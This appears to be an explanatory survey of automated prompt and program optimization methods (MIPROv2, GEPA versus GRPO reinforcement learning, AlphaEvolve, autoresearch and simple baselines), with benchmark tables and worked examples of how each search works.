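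These results don't show that prompting generally beats fine-tuning. The fine-tuning step was trained only on the model's own successes, and Soylu and colleagues say that a stronger fine-tuning method might make prompt optimization unnecessary. The software company Databricks later compared the two approaches on document extraction with GPT-4.1. According to DSPy's documentation, fine-tuning alone added 1.9 points, prompt search with GEPA added 2.1, and both together added 4.8.

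### Use and standing in 2026

MIPROv2 remains in use and is also available in two toolkits for testing applications built on language models. Ragas' *Optimizers API Reference* lists an optimizer based on DSPy's version, and DeepEval offers MIPROv2 in its prompt optimizer.

DSPy's selection guide rates MIPROv2 as "state of the art" when both instructions and examples need tuning. But it recommends trying plain bootstrapping first, and warns that examples tend to overfit while instructions usually carry over better to new inputs. DSPy's developers advise using MIPROv2 with at least 200 examples and 40 trials. They say a simple optimization run costs about $2 and takes about ten minutes, but the selection guide warns that a single run of MIPROv2 or GEPA can use hundreds of dollars' worth of model calls. The developers report that, in an informal run, MIPROv2 raised the score of a question-answering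 agent using GPT-4o-mini from 24 to 51 percent.

A recent comparison is less favourable. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) tested optimizers on GSM8K with the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, averaging three runs for each setting:

| Procedure | Random search over examples | MIPROv2 | ClusterFewshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of prompt search | 85.6 | 84.8 | 87.8 |
| Two rounds of prompt search | 86.1 | 82.8 | 87.9 |
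| Weight tuning, then prompt search | 87.2 | 83.1 | 87.9 |

MIPROv2 scored lower than the simpler random search in all three settings, and a second round lowered its score. The difference after one round is within the variation between runs, and the comparison may be biased because it comes from a paper that presents its own method. MIPROv2's main advantage also matters little on GSM8K, because the program has only one step and the instructions are simple.

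GEPA is now the main alternative to MIPROv2, and its developers report higher scores. MIPROv2 uses only a numerical score for each answer, whereas GEPA can also use a written explanation of what went wrong. According to DSPy's guide, MIPROv2 may give better results for the same budget when no such explanation is available.

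## GEPA: prompt revision from written feedback, compared with reinforcement learning

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, revises prompts using a written record of each attempt, including the model's reasoning, its search results and the grader's comments. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced the method in *GEPA* in July 2025, claiming that it can beat reinforcement learning with far fewer attempts. They extended the main tests from four tasks to six in a February 2026 revision, and the paper appeared that year at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

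### How GEPA revises a prompt

The user supplies a program with simple starting prompts, a scorer, a limit on rollouts and two sets of tasks. GEPA draws examples to learn from out of the feedback set and uses the development set to compare candidates. It scores the starting program on every development task and then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a parent from the pool of candidates, using the Pareto rule described below.
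2. Pick one module of the parent. GEPA takes the modules in turn.
3. Run the parent on a small batch of feedback tasks, three in the paper's experiments. Save the module's inputs, reasoning and outputs, along with the scores and any written feedback.
4. Show a language model the module's prompt and these records, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a new prompt.
5. Run the new candidate on the same three tasks, and discard it unless its average beats the parent's.
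6. If it passes, score it on every development task and add it to the pool.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the development set.

GEPA revises prompts using written feedback from the scorer. A scorer for code, for example, compiles, runs and times the code, and these steps produce error messages that GEPA can use along with the final score. On questions that need several articles, the feedback lists the articles that the program still had to find at each step. Suppose a question asks for the population of an island group, and the first search finds only an article about one parish there. A score of zero doesn't show which step failed, but a note that the article on the island group is still missing points to the second search query as the problem.

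The request to the revising model stays the same throughout. It is for any strategy that seems to work in general and for niche facts about the task, because the model may not have access to those facts later.

Testing a revision on three tasks takes few rollouts, but the result is noisy. If a revision leaves the true accuracy unchanged at 50 percent and the answers are independent, it will still beat its parent about a third of the time. With 300 development tasks, a rejected revision takes 6 rollouts and an accepted one takes 306, even if it passed by luck. Agrawal and colleagues report that most of GEPA's rollouts go to scoring candidates on the development set, and they suggest using a smaller set.

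GEPA can also merge two lines of descent. It looks for two candidates that share an ancestor, score at least as well as that ancestor and differ from it in different modules. If the ancestor has prompts (q₀, r₀) for searching and reading, one descendant might have (q₁, r₀) and the other (q₀, r₂). The merged candidate is (q₁, r₂), which requires no new text from a model. If a module has changed in both descendants, the merged candidate uses the version from the descendant with the higher score. Merges are rare because these conditions are strict, and the experiments allowed at most five per run.

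### Choosing which prompt to revise

One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The candidates that no other candidate dominates form the Pareto frontier. GEPA draws parents from this frontier instead of always revising the candidate with the best average. Take three prompts and three development tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
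|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The best score on each task is 1. A and C reach it on task 1, A alone on task 2 and B alone on task 3. A dominates C, because it matches C on tasks 1 and 3 and beats it on task 2, so GEPA drops C from the draw. A leads on two tasks and B on one, so GEPA picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. Selection by average score would always pick A and rank B no higher than C, although B is the only prompt that solves task 3.

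If no rewrite of A does better than A, the averaging rule still uses the rest of the budget on A. Under the Pareto rule, the chance of drawing A five times in a row is (2/3)⁵, or 13 percent, so the search will probably return to B within five draws. A revision of B might keep whatever solves task 3 and add what tasks 1 and 2 need, which would put it ahead of A. B's success on task 3 could also be luck, since one good rollout is enough to lead on a task. The search still picks the final prompt by average score, so the Pareto rule affects only which prompts it revises.

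Agrawal and colleagues compared selection rules on four tasks with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The starting prompts averaged 48.8 percent. Always revising the best candidate raised this to 54.9, keeping the top four candidates gave 54.0, and the Pareto rule gave 61.3. In one run that always revised the best candidate, the search found an improvement immediately, then used the rest of its budget on attempts to refine it.

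### A learned prompt

For the second search on HotpotQA, the starting prompt was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA turned this into more than a page of instructions for GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model. They contain:

- An explanation of the step's purpose, which is to find the documents that the first search missed.
- General lessons, such as "Avoid merely paraphrasing the original question or restating known facts from summary_1."
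- Examples of what to look for. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for something like "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".
- A procedure for spotting people, places or topics that the summary mentions but does not cover.
- Rules for the output, which should be a short question or keyword phrase.

Most of this would help with any question of the same type, although the Madeira example probably comes from a training question. The prompts also work with other models. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini prompts developed entirely with Qwen3-8B, its average over six tasks rose from 53.0 to 62.0 percent. With prompts that MIPROv2 optimized directly for GPT-4.1 mini, the average was only 58.7 percent. GEPA's prompts were also up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which include worked examples.

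Prompts can also fill up with notes on individual tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied GEPA in two phases to an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, mostly as named lessons for particular tasks. The paper links this to negative transfer, in which lessons from some tasks hurt performance on others. The request for niche facts may encourage such notes.

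### The comparison with GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question and a scorer gives each answer i a reward rᵢ. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) gives the advantage of each answer as Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε), where r̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A gradient step then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 3 answers out of 12 are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 12 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

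Agrawal and colleagues ran GRPO on Qwen3-8B with 24,000 rollouts per task. The table shows percentage scores on held-out tasks. PUPA tests whether a system can get help from an outside model without revealing the user's personal data. The last two rows show results on maths tasks.

| Task | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
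| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beats GRPO by 5.9 points on average, and its largest lead is 19 points, on HotpotQA. The July 2025 version covered only the first four tasks and reported an average lead of 10 points and a maximum of 20. The maths tasks lowered the average, because GRPO wins by 6 points on AIME and the two are practically level on LiveBench-Math. The abstract of the February 2026 version still gives the old figures, but that of the conference version, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues' *GEPA* (2026), gives an average lead of 6 points over six tasks and a maximum of 19.

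The comparison with MIPROv2 is closer to an equal-budget test, because GEPA's rollout limit on each task was within about 10 percent of what MIPROv2 had used. GEPA scored higher on all six tasks with both models. Its average lead was 7.0 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.6 on GPT-4.1 mini, where it averaged 65.2. The lead of "over 10 percentage points" in the conference abstract therefore describes the best cases. The abstract's example, a 12-point lead on AIME, matches the Qwen3-8B result, but more than half of that lead comes from MIPROv2 lowering the score from 27.3 to 20.0.

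Written feedback alone doesn't explain GEPA's advantage. TextGrad and Trace, two other optimizers that can use it, averaged only 59.1 and 56.3 on GPT-4.1 mini with the same scorers and feedback and similar budgets. But they could not use separate feedback for each module, so GEPA had some extra information. Merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 1.1 points but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 2.5, with a drop of about 10 points on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the merges came at the wrong time, since they used the same settings for both models.

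### Was it a fair test of reinforcement learning?

GRPO raised the score by only 1 point on HotpotQA and lowered it by 1 point on IFBench, two of the tasks where GEPA beat it. Better prompts alone added 20 points on HotpotQA. The size of GEPA's lead therefore depends partly on how well the researchers set up reinforcement learning.

Each GRPO run had 500 steps, with 12 answers to each of 4 questions per step. The researchers tried several settings by hand and checked validation scores every 20 steps so they could stop early. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. GEPA's lead was similar when they trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, so LoRA is probably not the main reason GRPO did worse. Gradients reportedly accumulated for 20 steps before each update, but it is unclear whether these were training steps or small batches within a step. The weights changed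 only 25 times in the whole run if they were training steps, and many more times if they were small batches.

GRPO's training was also modest. HotpotQA, IFBench and HoVer each had 150 training questions, so GRPO trained on each question about 13 times. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent projects often use up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts, many more than the 24,000 in their test.

The GEPA paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. But the full search used 3,593, and nobody could have known at rollout 678 that the best prompt had already been found. Over complete runs, GRPO used between 3.4 and 13 times as many rollouts as GEPA. GRPO may also have reached its best version before its last rollout, which would narrow the gap further.

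Rollout counts exclude GEPA's calls to the model that revises prompts. GEPA made only 17 to 90 of these calls per run on Qwen3-8B, at most about 5 percent of the number of rollouts. In each call, the model reads several records and writes a long prompt, but including these calls would not change the overall comparison. Rollout counts also exclude the computation GRPO uses to calculate gradients from its rollouts. GEPA's longer prompts add computation to every later use, while a trained model can keep a short prompt. Rollouts are a sensible unit when each attempt is slow or involves expensive tools, but they are a poor measure of total computation.

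GEPA also received more information per rollout than GRPO. On HotpotQA, it got the names of missing articles, while GRPO got only a score. Agrawal and colleagues see this as the point of the method, since ordinary reinforcement learning discards such information. The result therefore shows the value of combining written feedback with a way to use it, but it doesn't show that searching over prompts is better than changing weights when both have the same information.

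The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Success on the four original tasks depends on habits that a person could write down, such as deciding what to search for next or which details to remove from a message. Competition maths depends more on skill that is hard to put into instructions, which may be why GRPO did better there.

### Longer training overtakes the prompt

Tiwari and colleagues, who include GEPA's lead author, ran reinforcement learning for much longer. They trained Qwen3-8B with an algorithm closely related to GRPO that computes advantages the same way. In CodeIO, the model predicts a program's output, and HoVer-hard is a difficult version of HoVer. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out questions.

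| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA prompt only | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| GEPA prompt first, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Alternating between the two | 43.7 | 22.9 |

On both tasks, reinforcement learning gained more than twice as much as the GEPA prompt. The CodeIO result came after 1,100 steps of 256 rollouts each, or about 280,000 rollouts, nearly 12 times as many as GRPO used in the original comparison. GEPA had far fewer, so the budgets were again unequal. But more rollouts might not have helped GEPA much. In an experiment on maths problems, *P^2O* (2026) found that GEPA's best score stopped rising after about eight iterations. The paper interprets this plateau as a sign that the prompt was nearly optimal, but the search could also have run out of useful revisions.

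Starting reinforcement learning from a GEPA prompt made no lasting difference, which suggests that the model eventually learned through training what the prompt had provided. Alternating between GEPA and reinforcement learning worked better. GEPA updates a set of up to eight prompts for the current model, the model trains with those prompts for six steps, and the cycle repeats. This matched the best accuracy of reinforcement learning with 51 percent fewer rollouts on CodeIO and HoVer-hard and 16 percent fewer on maths, counting GEPA's rollouts. A more capable model, GPT-5.2, wrote the prompt revisions, so some of the improvement may come from its knowledge.

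Prompts were most useful at the start of training. In one test, the model had to find a path between two points in a network, and at first it almost never succeeded. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps, because all the advantages are zero when every answer in a group fails. When GEPA and reinforcement learning alternated, scores began to rise around step 50, because the feedback showed where each path went wrong and GEPA could turn that into instructions.

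The alternating method also changed the model's behaviour less for the same accuracy. A model trained on maths with ordinary reinforcement learning scored near zero after a second round of training on HoVer-hard, while a model from the alternating method learned the second task almost as well as one with no earlier training. Prompt revision improves results quickly from a few informative failures, but long weight training can reach higher scores. How much each contributes depends on the task. In the same paper's maths experiments, nearly all the improvement came from the weights.

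### When prompts can be learned

Experiments by Gao and colleagues help explain why prompt search succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. They tested whether real differences between prompts, rather than chance variation in the answers, predict success by running their own search on ten AIME questions, one at a time. The search's improvement on a question rose roughly linearly with how much the starting prompts differed in their true success rate on it.

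With K questions and M answers to each, chance variation shrinks in proportion to 1/(KM), but the real differences between prompts can also shrink as K grows. On IFBench, a prompt that helps with one instruction tends to help with others, so the ratio of real differences to chance variation holds steady as questions are added. The ratio falls on AIME, where different prompts work better on different questions.

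This fits the results on Qwen3-4B, a smaller version of the model Agrawal and colleagues tested. GEPA raised its IFBench score from 35.0 to 39.1 percent but left its AIME 2025 score almost unchanged, at 46.9 against 47.0. The search by Gao and colleagues reached 54.0 on AIME using only the two questions on which the prompts differed most. Giving GEPA the same two questions as either its feedback set or its development set didn't help. On IFBench, using fewer questions made the results worse, and a search on a single question scored 35.4.

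The learned AIME prompts also differ. GEPA's prompt included advice for a specific geometry problem about line segments of fixed length between two axes, which suggests that it had memorized parts of the training questions. The prompt from the two-question search consisted mainly of instructions to think aloud, include doubts and go back over steps.

Agrawal and colleagues reported gains from GEPA on AIME, but their test had only 30 questions, and each model answered each question five times. The rise from 27.3 to 32.0 percent on Qwen3-8B amounts to 7 more correct answers out of 150, which could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 mini gave 15 more correct answers, which is harder to explain by chance. Gao and colleagues averaged 64 answers per question, so their measurements are less noisy, but they didn't test GPT-4.1 mini. Prompts may help some models with competition maths but not others.

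Making a prompt worse is much easier than improving it. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for text that would lower scores without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt, which included trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins, cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in. Such a large drop shows that the model is sensitive to format, but it doesn't mean that a better prompt could teach it more mathematics.

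### Reading all the runs at once

GEPA gives its revising model three attempts at a time, so the model can miss patterns that appear only across many runs. The single-pass method of Singh and colleagues avoids this problem by giving a coding agent a fixed collection of runs. The agent writes code to count failures and repeated actions and to compute success rates by type of task, then reads the runs that look most informative. In one case, the coding agent found that an agent had called the same tool 284 times, and that 123 of those calls were exact repeats. Across 24 runs of the method, the coding agent made 184 tool calls to compute statistics and 510 to read individual attempts.

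When all methods had only the fixed set of tasks, the single pass raised scores by an average of 16.6 points across four benchmarks, compared with 10.9 for GEPA. The biggest gap was on customer service for a telephone company, where the single pass raised the score from 19.2 to 39.2 percent and GEPA's prompt scored 17.5 percent. GEPA had a budget of 120 scored attempts, far below the thousands in its original tests. Doubling that budget on the telephone task produced the same prompt.

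Singh and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Statistics over a fixed collection avoid the noise of small batches, but the collection covers only the agent's behavior with the old prompt, so the coding agent can't detect new kinds of mistakes caused by the new prompt. Continuing to run the agent during the search can reveal those mistakes, and the search's estimates improve as the budget grows.

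### From prompts to code

GEPA can also search for solutions to particular problems. Agrawal and colleagues used the same programming tasks for feedback and for selection. Overfitting was no longer a concern because each program only had to work on its own task. In one test, GPT-4o wrote low-level code for an AMD chip. With up to ten attempts per task, its programs used an average of 4.25 percent of the chip's capacity for vector operations. GEPA raised this to 30.5 percent, helped by feedback that could include passages relevant to each error from the technical manuals. With a single prompt from the search, GPT-4o reached 26.9 percent without looking anything up in the manuals. Agrawal and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

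Other researchers have let GEPA edit the code of whole agents, with mixed success. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, the version that could change code produced no valid candidates in the first phase. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) also used Terminal-Bench and gave the revising model the entire agent. For the MiniSWE agent, the winning candidate included changes to the code that runs shell commands.

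## AlphaEvolve: evolving programs against an automatic scorer

Google DeepMind had already built systems that use search to solve a particular problem, as GEPA did in its tests on chip code. The first was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* in 2023. It evolves a single function inside a program that people have written. FunSearch gives a model with fixed weights two earlier versions of the function, ordered by score, and the model writes a new one. The scorer runs the whole program and discards versions that crash or give invalid output. The rest go into separate populations, called islands, so that one early success can't take over the search. From time to time, FunSearch clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from a good version on a surviving island. Its best-known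 result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line, where each point has n coordinates and each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. The evolved function set the order in which a simple procedure tried to add points. In eight dimensions, this produced a cap set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. The results took about a million samples from the model.

### How AlphaEvolve works

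*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended FunSearch's approach from one short function to whole files of code. FunSearch evolved up to 20 lines of Python and needed a scorer that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines in any programming language, its evaluations can run for hours on many machines, and it needs only thousands of model samples.

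The user supplies a complete program and a function called `evaluate`, which returns one or more scores. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed. The initial code in these blocks can be trivial, such as a function that always returns the same number.

AlphaEvolve's archive is a program database that stores programs with their scores and outputs. It has to supply good programs for refinement while preserving different approaches. Its algorithm draws on FunSearch's islands and on MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates into a grid by their traits and keeps the best one in each cell. The traits can include program length and code complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). A long program can then survive even if a short one scores higher, because the two occupy different cells.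 GEPA's Pareto rule similarly keeps prompts that score highest on different tasks.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro write the changes. Flash is faster and supplies many candidates, while Pro occasionally contributes a better one. The models can also write extra instructions for the prompt, which evolve much like Promptbreeder's mutation prompts and are kept in a separate database.

AlphaEvolve can score candidates in stages of increasing difficulty, advancing only those that did well in the earlier stages. This saves a lot of computation, since a full evaluation can take around 100 compute-hours. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing several scores at once often improved the one they cared about. They suggest that programs that excel on different measures give the model more varied examples to build on.

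They illustrate the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier:

1. **Draw programs from the database.** The parent, which the model will edit, classifies 86.2 percent of images correctly. Its average over two measures is 0.624. An earlier program with an average of 0.513 comes along as inspiration.
2. **Build the prompt.** It contains both programs with their scores, the rules for writing edits and a request for a new idea.
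3. **Get a proposal.** The model comments that the network is small and could be better protected against overfitting. It proposes replacing three of the network's building blocks with six, and the optimizer Adam with AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step.
4. **Apply the edits.** The model writes each edit as a diff, which pairs the exact passage to remove with its replacement. AlphaEvolve finds the old passages in the parent and swaps in the new ones, producing a child program.
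5. **Score the child.** The evaluator runs `evaluate`, which measures how well the new version performs.
6. **Store the result.** A promising child enters the database, where later prompts can use it as a parent or as inspiration.

### Matrix multiplication and open problems

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the school method takes 4³ = 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2 × 2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. Algorithms of this type compute R products, each multiplying a weighted sum of the entries of matrix A by a weighted sum of the entries of matrix B:

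mᵣ = (Σ uᵣ,ᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ) · (Σ vᵣ,ᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ), for r = 1, …, R

Every entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the products m₁ to m_R. Finding a faster algorithm means finding weights that give the exact answer with a smaller R.

AlphaEvolve rewrote a standard program that searches for these weights by gradient descent, rather than proposing the weights directly. The scorer ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the lowest R that version reached and how often it did so. It rounded the weights to whole or half numbers to make sure the algorithm was exact. One evolved program took 15 mutations, which among other things added random noise and a penalty for weights far from whole or half numbers.

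The search found an algorithm with R = 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Applied recursively to large N × N matrices, it needs about N^2.792 multiplications (log₄ 48 ≈ 2.792), compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's algorithm. The practical gain is mostly limited to complex matrices, because one complex multiplication takes three or four real ones. AlphaEvolve set new records for 14 matrix sizes, but the record for 3 × 3 matrices is still 23 multiplications.

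Novikov and colleagues call the 48-multiplication result the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. The result is new for exact algorithms that work over the complex numbers and can be applied recursively to larger matrices. They acknowledge in a footnote that other methods use fewer than 49 multiplications but can't be applied recursively. An earlier DeepMind system reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1.

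The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Many improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one; the previous record was 592. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

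On many of these problems, each candidate was a search program that received the best construction so far and tried to improve it within a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds. Early programs made large gains from crude starting points, while later ones specialized in small refinements, so a record could depend on several different programs run in sequence. As in GEPA's chip-code tests, overfitting isn't a concern, because anyone can check whether 593 spheres fit.

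Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. On matrix multiplication, they tested five changes: no evolution, no problem-specific context in the prompt, no evolving instructions, only a small model, and permission to change only one function. On the sphere problem, they tested the first two. Every change lowered the results over three runs with the same computing budget. In the version without evolution, the model received the same starting program every time, so the test shows that building on earlier programs helped, but not that the search needs such an elaborate database.

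In all these runs, AlphaEvolve improves the solution to a problem without changing the models, database rules or control code used to find it. A better way to pack spheres doesn't help it solve the next problem. In searches over agent code, by contrast, each candidate is itself a system for solving tasks.

### Savings in Google's data centres and in Gemini's training

The exception arises when the solution is code that AlphaEvolve or its models depend on. Google used it on four such problems.

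The first was Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't take more jobs, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks the available machines. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved score is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

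and the job goes to a machine with a high score. Suppose it would take half the free processors and half the free memory of machine A. A's score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. On machine B it would take half the processors but only a tenth of the memory, which gives −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The rule prefers A, because B would be left with plenty of memory and fewer processors to go with it.

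Novikov and colleagues developed the rule in a simulator using past workloads and tested it on recent ones that the search had not used. After Google deployed it company-wide, measurements showed that it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. The researchers preferred it to a rule learned by deep reinforcement learning, partly because it is a few lines of code that engineers can read and debug.

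The second problem was to speed up a kernel, a low-level program for matrix multiplication that Google uses to train Gemini. The kernel divides large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the tile size. The scorer timed each version on real chips, using half of the matrix shapes collected from users. The other half formed the held-out set. The new rule made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1 percent. Optimizing the kernel took days instead of months.

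The 1.23-times kernel speedup and the 1 percent saving in training time are compatible if the kernel accounts for a small part of training. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or about 81 percent, of its former time. If that saves 1 percent of total training time, the kernel used to take up about 5 percent of the total.

Here a search with fixed weights speeds up later weight training. The search trained no model, since its scorer only measured running time. The new tile sizes leave the mathematical operation unchanged, so a training run with the same number of steps uses the same training compute, counted in operations, but finishes sooner. Google can end the run earlier or use the saved time for more training.

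The other two problems contributed less to training. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in an upcoming Google AI chip, but the standard design tools later found the same improvement independently. AlphaEvolve also sped up a widely used attention kernel, part of the code for running a finished model, by 32 percent. Human experts confirmed the new version was correct for all possible inputs.

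These results form a loop, because Gemini writes the changes that speed up the training of later Gemini models. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as moderate and say that each round takes months. Ten further savings of 1 percent would shorten training by just under 10 percent. As a natural next step, they propose distilling what the current models achieve with AlphaEvolve's help into new ones. That would change the new models' weights, whereas a faster kernel only shortens the training that produces them.

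### Autoresearch: training inside the scorer

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a coding agent edits the script that trains a small language model. The agent can change the model's architecture, the optimizer or any other setting. Each experiment is a complete training run of exactly five minutes, according to his announcement, which Garry's List quotes. The score is the trained model's error on validation text, in bits per byte. If a change lowers the error, the agent keeps it and builds on it.

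Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Applying them together to a larger but still fairly small model cut its training time by 11 percent. A separate overnight run, logged on GitHub, lowered the validation error by 2.8 percent, from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte.

Autoresearch, like AlphaEvolve, keeps the coding agent's weights fixed. But autoresearch trains a new model for every score, so its search consists largely of training runs. It keeps the script and discards most of the resulting weights. AlphaEvolve's work on the Gemini kernel involved no such training. This difference comes from the scorer rather than the search method, since AlphaEvolve can also score candidates by training a model, as in the image classifier example.

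Choosing changes by their validation error biases that error, as on any development set, so the result on the larger model is better evidence. The five-minute limit may also favour changes that speed up early learning but don't help in a longer run. An early success in the GitHub log was halving the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each update. This can allow more updates in five minutes, and the benefit might shrink with more time. The 11 percent gain suggests at least some of the improvements carry over, but how they would perform at Gemini's scale is an open question.

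### New results and open versions

Since 2025, researchers have applied AlphaEvolve to many more problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports results on 67 problems, some obtained by combining it with other tools. The paper also describes work that used AlphaEvolve to prove limits on how well any fast algorithm can approximate solutions to certain problems. According to Znews' *Google gây sốc*, a Vietnamese press report, AlphaEvolve has also improved lower bounds on five Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest number of people that guarantees a group of r who all know each other or s who are all strangers. Each bound rose by one, for example from 60 to 61 for R(3, 13). The previous bounds had stood for 6 to 20 years.

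Google Cloud now documents AlphaEvolve as one of its products. In *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, Google Cloud recommends it especially for hard optimization problems and asks users for working code and the measures by which to judge it. Google DeepMind is also combining agents with stricter checking. In *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) use teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research.

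DeepMind hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code, but other groups have written similar open systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With the same settings and budget for each system, it beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine.

### Whether the results needed evolution

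*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Random sampling asks a model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model some earlier programs, picked at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. The table shows six of the nine problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

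| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
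| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. The models' training data ended months before AlphaEvolve's release, so the models could not have memorized its answers.

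In this comparison, AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, but the simple methods used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than those AlphaEvolve used. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because of the cost, so some of its results may reflect bad luck. On the last two problems in the table, no other method came close to AlphaEvolve. Selection by score can't fully explain this, because ShinkaEvolve also selects by score and did worst on both. The larger budget, the expert knowledge or some other part of AlphaEvolve may have made the difference.

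Gideoni and colleagues found that expert knowledge in the prompt can greatly affect results. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published circle-packing result in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes hints such as where to place the larger circles, but in one of three runs with a prompt that gave little more than the problem. Giving one system a better prompt in a comparison can therefore make that system's search look more efficient than it is.

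How people formulate a problem can matter even more. For the uncertainty inequality, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make it easier to optimize. All three methods they ran reached 0.3482, more than ten times the gain from search alone.

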